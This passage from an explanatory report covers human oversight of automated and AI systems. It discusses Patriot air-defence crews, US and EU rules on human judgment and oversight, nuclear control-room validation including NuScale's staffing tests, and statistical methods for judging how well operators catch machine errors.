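Crew size depends on how long people can supervise as well as on how many tasks they have. Two consoles staffed day and night require 336 operator-hours a week (2 × 168). If each person can spend 40 hours a week at a console, the battery needs nine operators. Four could cover the same hours by working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, but they would have no time for refresher training. Drzymala and colleagues report that Patriot operators on deployment typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time and rarely practise monitoring for that long beforehand.

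In a small crew, people also take over each other's jobs, which the soldiers regarded as inevitable. Doctrine should therefore state the minimum crew for each mode and what the crew must stop doing if it falls below that number. If a battery can keep only one person at the consoles overnight, for example, the assistant's independent check no longer exists, even if the procedures still mention it.

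#### When to stop using the system

Operators need conditions for stopping that they can recognise without debate. For the battery, these might be an IFF failure, the loss of both links to the command post, two false tracks in an hour, or new classification software the crew has not trained on. A vague condition such as "when the system appears unreliable" leaves a tired lieutenant to decide whether to switch off a defence that others depend on.

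Stopping can be partial. The battery could keep its radar running and pass tracks to a neighbouring unit, or fire only with the command post's consent. The doctrine also has to specify who takes over the defence and who may restart the system. Otherwise commanders will be under pressure to ignore the stopping conditions when they matter most.

### When a problem should go back to design

Officials often dismissed Patriot's performance problems as training issues. An analyst can use the chain to check whether training is a realistic remedy:

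| Finding | Why training is not enough | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Expert crews cannot decide in the time available | Practice cannot shorten every radio call or flight time | Earlier detection, a different mode, closed airspace |
| The cues do not reach the operators | Nobody can interpret information they do not have | A new display or data link |
| Well-trained crews keep making the same mistake | The design invites it | A different control, order or mode |
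| Operators take longer to qualify than they stay | Most of the crew will always be learners | A simpler system or longer postings |

The Tornado shootdown of 2003 fits the second row best. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's account gives ten seconds or less, so lack of time was probably not the main obstacle. But the battery's poor links to other units left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which more training could not have supplied.

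One practical test is to give the task to the best operators available without telling them about the fault, since their success would prove little if they already knew to look for it. If they fail, the problem should go back to the designers. If they succeed where ordinary crews fail, training may work, if the organisation has the resources to bring ordinary crews up to that level.

Even when training can solve a problem, changing the design may be cheaper. Suppose operators need two extra days to learn to avoid a confusing control, and 400 new operators arrive each year. Over 20 years, that adds up to 16,000 operator-days of training, not counting refresher courses or mistakes by operators who forget what they learned. A software change might cost less and would also protect operators who missed the course. Programme managers have an incentive to overlook this, because the developer pays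 for the software change and somebody else pays for the training.

The Army has to train people for the system it has while it waits for a better one, so a temporary training measure is often sensible. It should have an expiry date and a named designer responsible for the permanent repair, because otherwise the training tends to take the place of that repair.

### The Pentagon's rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force.

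The directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what its autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. According to the Department of Defense's summary, systems must also have performed suitably under realistic conditions.

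These clauses cover the right subjects, but they set no standard of performance, refresher interval or minimum crew. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition. A requirement like the one for challenging a classification would give the phrase a practical meaning by stating what the operator must be able to judge, how well and how quickly.

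The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems that operators supervise, including those that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. Patriot's automatic mode is a defence of this kind. The exemption is understandable, since such systems existed long before the directive, but the type of weapon involved in the 2003 shootdowns can therefore be exempt from the directive's most demanding check. The clauses on interfaces and training still apply to exempt systems.

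#### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, with annual reviews after that. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and, as AP reported, also directs the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. There was no public sign of a new directive by October 2026, so the 2023 version remains the latest publicly available.

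The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more specific rules in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which it completed on 10 June and which is not law. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would strengthen requirements for interfaces more than for crews, because a system could provide all this data to an operator who had not learned to interpret it.

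Existing guidance has not always had much effect on projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials from four of ten military AI projects said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. By February, the office that manages education about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

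#### Targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which governs how its forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which the Pentagon has not released. A new chapter on the future contrasts present systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

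The chapter describes a possible future and does not by itself authorise any weapon to fire without consent. The doctrine still makes commanders responsible for the effects of attacks and warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The phrase "human monitoring" is not specific enough to base training requirements on, because it could describe an operator who has 30 seconds to veto a strike or one who watches a strike that nobody can stop. An operator with a veto needs to practise recognising errors and intervening in time. If nobody can stop the strike, training cannot help the operator prevent an error, so the checks would have to come before the system was switched on. The doctrine recognises a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, and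 the excerpts Bloomberg quotes do not define the monitor's job either.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates civilian systems and excludes those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For high-risk AI systems, it divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Subject | Provider's duty (Article 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26) |
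|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training |
| Authority | Let overseers disregard or reverse the output | Give them the necessary authority and support |
| Stopping | Provide a stop button or similar procedure | Suspend use if the system may present a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |
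| Monitoring | Let overseers detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions |

Article 26 is unusual in naming authority and support as well as training. An overseer who understands an error but may not overrule the system cannot act as a safeguard. The deployer also has to work out whether each overseer has time to check their cases. Only the deployer can do this, because a provider can describe a system's limits without knowing how many cases each overseer will handle.

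Article 14 also requires that systems enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a modest aim, because Bahner and colleagues found that people who had only been told about possible failures checked less than those who had experienced some. Neither article says how well overseers must detect errors or how often they must practise. A deployer could therefore give staff a short presentation on automation bias and claim to have trained them, although a regulator might not accept that this gives them the necessary competence.

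These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A hospital or employer that needs a year to train its overseers would have to finish its task analysis and start training by December 2026 to be ready for the first date.

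## How do you test the complete system before and after it enters service?

Interface rules, task analyses and training requirements rest on predictions about how people will work with a machine. Integrated system validation tests these predictions together. Trained crews respond to realistic events in a simulator, using the finished design's actual displays and procedures, and testers compare the results with limits they set in advance. A good result applies to the system as tested, so the owner also needs a way to notice when later changes have made the result out of date.

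### What the nuclear regulator expects

The NRC sets out its expectations in NUREG-0711. The 2012 revision is still current, and the latest edition of NUREG-0700, the control-room interface guidelines, refers to it (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). Before validation, analysts make two checks that need no crew. They compare the displays, alarms and controls first with the task analysis, to find anything operators need but do not have, and then with the design guidelines. Designers correct the significant faults before crews take part in validation.

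The validation itself should have these features:

- Crews like those who will run the plant, with a normal spread of age and experience. Designers, people who took part in earlier tests and crews known to be especially good should not take part.
- A simulator of the whole control room, including displays that no scenario needs, with the plant's real delays, noise and lighting.
- The procedures and crew sizes that the plant will use, including the smallest permitted crew.
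- Scenarios that include failures of sensors, automation and displays, sudden changes in workload, and situations designed to provoke mistakes.
- A limit for each measure, with a stated basis such as an engineering calculation or the performance of an existing plant.

The NRC also tells applicants not to fill the test with easy or textbook events. One of its examples is a leak from a reactor's radioactive water circuit into the clean one when the radiation monitors have failed. The monitors would normally reveal the leak by detecting radiation in the clean circuit. Without them, the crew must work out the cause from slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other explanations. No procedure fully covers this, so the scenario tests whether the crew understands the plant.

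Measures are either pass/fail or diagnostic. Whether the crew isolates the leak in time could be a pass/fail measure, while a diagnostic measure, such as the number of screens they opened, would help explain a slow response. The applicant must resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the NRC accepts the design.

Testers who expect the design to work can also distort the results by giving a crew hints without meaning to, and operators try harder when they know people are watching. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), an earlier guide to the method, discusses these biases. To limit them, applicants use standard briefings, script telephone replies from outside the control room and rehearse with people who will not take part in the actual test.

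Choosing scenarios is harder if the automation changes the division of work as it runs. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, found little guidance for people who design or review such systems. Even with four tasks, each done by either the computer or the crew, there are 16 possible divisions of work and 240 changes from one to another. Testers can try only some of these changes, and should start with those most likely to leave nobody responsible for a task.

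The NRC developed NUREG-0711 for large conventional reactors. Because some new reactors may need few operators or none, NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets reviewers focus on the parts of a newer design that matter most for safety. This is sensible if the designers have correctly identified what people will have to do, but the tasks left to people are easy to overlook in a plant meant to run itself.

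### A published validation

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant in which operators run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. US rules would have required a licensed operator at the controls for each reactor. NuScale proposed six operators for all 12 and tested the idea in a simulator. It later tested crews of three.

| Date | Crews | Scenarios | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
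| August 2016 | Two crews of six | Three, with heavy workload | NuScale concluded that six operators were enough |
| 2018 | Three crews of six | 12, for the full validation | Several errors, none with safety consequences |
| May 2019 | Two crews of three | Three, with heavy workload | Crews met every acceptance criterion |

Nuclear Engineering International describes the 2016 test, half of which the NRC audited. Before the 2018 validation, crews attended 56 lectures over nine weeks, and each crew then had 36 simulator sessions over ten weeks, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019). NRC staff audited the scenarios and test plan before the validation, while NuScale could still correct them.

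The regulator, the NRC, assessed the first two tests in *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its safety evaluation. NuScale had chosen nine formerly licensed operators, eight people with other nuclear operating experience and five engineers with none. The NRC found this mix representative of future crews and accepted the proposed six-person crew.

NuScale departed from NUREG-0711 by letting people who had worked on the design help observe the validation. It argued that they could best recognise where the design missed its aims. To limit bias, it added two independent observers, kept their original notes and used objective criteria for the most serious problems. This is a reasonable way to find faults, although designers may still excuse the less serious ones.

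A bigger weakness of the 2019 test is that all its participants had already taken part in the 2018 validation, according to NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020). They had months of practice on the simulator, so the result is better evidence about experienced crews than about new ones.

Testers could also learn little about the crew from a safe outcome in these tests. NuScale's analysis of the accidents that the plant must withstand does not depend on any operator action, so the reactors should stay safe in those accidents even if the crew misunderstands what is happening. The risk analysis, which covers a wider range of events, identified only two important human actions, and operators would have about 30 minutes to take the more urgent one. Testers therefore needed to measure what the crews noticed and did, as well as how the plant ended up.

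Nobody had built a NuScale plant, so the company checked its simulator against engineering calculations. Under NUREG-0711, an applicant must later compare the finished control room, procedures and training with the design it tested. In June 2019, the NRC's staff checked that changes NuScale made after the validation had not undermined the validation results.

### Measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Main weakness |
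|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Simulator records of actions, times and plant state | Good automation can hide a poor crew |
| Questions during a freeze | Testers stop the simulation, blank the screens and ask what is happening | Rewards memory and hints at what matters |
| Workload rating | Operators rate how demanding the work was | A low rating may mean that they stopped checking |
| Eye tracking | Cameras record where operators look | Looking is not the same as understanding |
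| Operators' opinions | Interviews and questionnaires | People cannot report what they did not notice |

Mica Endsley introduced the best-known freeze method, the situation awareness global assessment technique, in the late 1980s. The tester pauses the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the pilot questions, such as which mode is active, whether the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude and how soon it will get there. The answers are checked against the simulator's data, so the score does not depend on how well informed the pilot feels. But a pilot who knows where to find a value has little reason to memorise it, and so can score poorly when the screens are blank. Testers can instead leave the screens on and time the answers, though the questions then add to the pilot's work.

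NuScale measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It looked for unusual changes in the ratings and then asked the operators about them. This is better than treating a low average as a success, because an operator with almost nothing to do may be slow to notice a failure.

The measures are most informative when they disagree. A crew that rates its awareness highly but answers the freeze questions badly misunderstands the state of the plant without realizing it. Averaging the two scores would hide this.

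### What a clean record proves

Suppose a crew has a probability p of missing a failure. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 20 trials, the answer is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

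| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In NuScale's 2019 test, two crews each ran three scenarios, for six runs in total. If each run is counted only as a pass or a failure, six passes cannot rule out a failure rate above one in three. The 2018 validation has a similar limitation. The NRC saw no clear cases of operators taking a wrong action, as opposed to omitting a right one, but acknowledged that such a small test was unlikely to reveal any.

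Even these bounds are too optimistic if the trials are not independent. A crew with a wrong belief about the automation may make the same mistake in every scenario that involves it. Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of trials:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per crew and r is the correlation between trials by the same crew. If three crews do ten trials each and r is 0.3, the 30 trials are worth about eight. The highest plausible miss rate rises from 10% to about 31%.

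Testers can learn more from a few trials by measuring the margin by which each crew passes. If a task has a 30-minute limit, six crews that finish in 10 to 14 minutes are better evidence that other crews will finish in time than six that take 28 or 29, though all 12 pass. These margins show little about crews that misdiagnose the fault and never start the right task, so testers still need scenarios in which a wrong diagnosis is tempting.

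### One surprise per crew

A crew is on guard after its first failure, so more trials with the same crew do not solve the problem. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with events such as a stall and an engine failure. The pilots handled the events well when they were presented in the familiar way used in training, but had more difficulty when the events were unexpected.

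Suppose 12 crews each supervise an automated system that works perfectly for four hours and then fails. Each crew then faces five more failures.

| | Trials | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Later failures | 60 | 4 | 7% |
| All | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |

If the system fails once every two years in service, the 42% is the best guide to how a crew will respond. Reporting only the overall rate would make the crews look more than three times as reliable. Even the first failure is not a complete surprise, because people who come to a simulator for a test expect something to go wrong.

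With three crews in 2018, NuScale could observe at most three responses to a first failure. Even if all three crews had responded correctly, the true miss rate could plausibly have been as high as 63%. Lowering that limit to 10% would have required 30 crews, or 180 operators. A company that cannot find that many can at least start with the failure it most needs to understand, give different crews different first failures, and report first-failure results separately.

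### Crews that are not ready

Poorly trained crews can make a trial almost useless, as happened in the 2006 test of Patriot's PDB-6 software. Under NUREG-0711, participants train until their performance is stable from one session to the next, and the applicant checks that it is stable before validation begins. The training should resemble what real operators will receive and must not rehearse the chosen scenarios.

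If stable crews still fail, testers can vary the training and the design separately. Suppose four groups of 20 operators each meet a wrong classification for the first time:

| Operators who caught the error, out of 20 | Standard training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Present display | 9 | 11 |
| Revised display | 16 | 18 |

The revised display helps seven more operators with either kind of training, while extra training helps only two more with either display, so the main fault is in the design. Training would have been a realistic remedy if it had raised the first row from 9 to 17. Few organisations can spare 80 operators for a full simulator, but a desktop version is enough if the problem concerns one display and one decision.

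A cheaper method is to replay each miss with the crew and find where the response failed. The simulator's records show whether the cue appeared. If it did, testers ask whether the operator saw it, knew what it meant and knew what to do. People may rationalise afterwards, so testers should collect the crew's answers before telling them what went wrong.

When a new system replaces an old one, tests should assess experienced operators separately, because their habits can lead them to press the wrong control where a newcomer would stop to look. Testing only newcomers would miss this problem, and testing only experienced operators could exaggerate it.

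### Testing human oversight of AI

Work on human oversight of AI has begun to define success in similar terms. Faas and colleagues describe oversight as effective when people can detect inaccurate or inadequate outputs and intervene appropriately. They draw on Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who set out four conditions for this. Each suggests a test:

| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The overseer can change the outcome | Reject a decision and check that it stays rejected |
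| The overseer knows enough to recognise a problem | Plant errors and count how many the overseer catches |
| The overseer is in control of their own conduct | Repeat the test at the end of a long shift |
| The overseer intends to do the job properly | Repeat it while the overseer has a quota to meet |

The share of errors caught is not enough by itself. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker (2025) proposed analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from the general willingness to reject them. The usual measure of ability is

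d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An overseer who catches 80% of errors and rejects 20% of correct outputs has a d′ of 1.7. Another who catches 95% but rejects half of the correct outputs has a d′ of 1.6. The second overseer catches more errors only by being more suspicious. The first could do much the same if told to reject more, so replacing one with the other would gain little.

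Planted errors should also be rare, as real ones usually are. Anthropic's test of approval prompts showed each tester only one dangerous command, so nobody could be on guard because of an earlier one. With more than 1,000 testers, it could also measure the refusal rate to within about two percentage points. Recruiting that many testers is feasible for a desk task that thousands of people can do, but a test in a hospital or control room will have far fewer participants and much wider uncertainty.

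### After the system enters service

Plants monitor performance from the day they first load fuel, most closely for the actions that matter most to safety, and the NRC does not expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. Much of the evidence comes from regular simulator training, where instructors can see a decline before it causes an accident. A change to the plant needs a new validation if it could alter operators' tasks, workload or likelihood of error, even if the screens stay the same.

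Software updates can change a system's behaviour without changing anything the operator sees. For example, if an update makes a car's cruise control ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above a certain speed, the same dashboard symbol now means something different. The developer should list changes in behaviour in the operator's terms, then repeat the timeline test and simulator trials for the tasks those changes affect.

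#### Retrained AI components

A retrained AI component can make fewer errors and still make the whole system worse. Suppose an air-defence classifier makes 20 errors in every 1,000 tracks, 18 of them on steeply descending aircraft. Operators have learned to check descending aircraft and catch 90% of those errors, but none of the others. Retraining halves the total to 10, but only two of those errors involve descending aircraft. Operators miss the other eight, up from two before retraining.

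| Errors per 1,000 tracks | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the classifier | 20 | 10 |
| Caught by operators | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| Not caught | 3.8 | 8.2 |

The classifier is twice as accurate, but more than twice as many errors get past the operators because they are now checking the wrong tracks. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this kind of problem in 2019 with people who worked with an AI before and after an update. Developers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same cases and list the ones that only the new version gets wrong. Operators need to practise on such cases before the new version enters service.

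#### Approval and override logs

Logs of approvals and overrides are cheap to collect and easy to misread. The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that operators override, and f is the share of right ones that they override needlessly.

Suppose the machine gets 5% of its recommendations wrong (e), and operators override 80% of the wrong ones (d) and 2% of the correct ones (f). The override rate is then 5.9%. If it falls to about 3.6% a year later, the machine may have improved, with e down to 2%, or operators may be checking less, with d down to 33%. The logged override rate is about the same in both cases, but 4 errors per 1,000 recommendations get through in the first and about 34 in the second.

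To tell them apart, someone has to examine a random sample of approved cases without seeing what the operator decided. If 300 sampled approvals contain no errors, at most about 1% of all approvals are likely to be wrong, by the same calculation as for clean trials. Logs should also record the software version, what information the operator opened and how long each decision took, because an operator who approves a two-page recommendation in three seconds has not read it.

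Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to log. Their content is more useful than their number, because a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to make them. Someone has to compare reports from different sites and tell every crew about any newly discovered weakness, so that the next crew can recognise it.

#### What should trigger a new analysis

An organisation should decide in advance which events will reopen the analysis, because afterwards there is always a reason to treat each one as minor. A workable list might be:

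| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or layout on a screen | Check against the design guidelines; a short trial if the display is critical |
| Same screen, different behaviour | Function list, timeline test and trials of the affected tasks |
| Retrained AI component | Comparison of errors by type; operator trials on the cases that changed |
| Smaller crew or shorter training | Task analysis and trials with the new crew |
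| Routine use of a mode meant for emergencies | Full analysis of that mode |
| Two incidents with the same misunderstanding | Review of the display, procedure and training together |
| Audit or simulator results below the standard | Search for the cause before any retraining |

The captain of the destroyer John S. McCain routinely used a backup steering mode meant for emergencies. This took the ship outside the conditions its designers had in mind, without requiring any change to its software or hardware.

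Small changes can add up to a large one, so the organisation should compare the current system with the last validated version as well as with last month's. Someone needs the authority to return to the validated version while the analysis is under way. For AI software, the organisation should therefore keep the old model, its settings and its training material available, and occasionally check that operators can still work with the old model.
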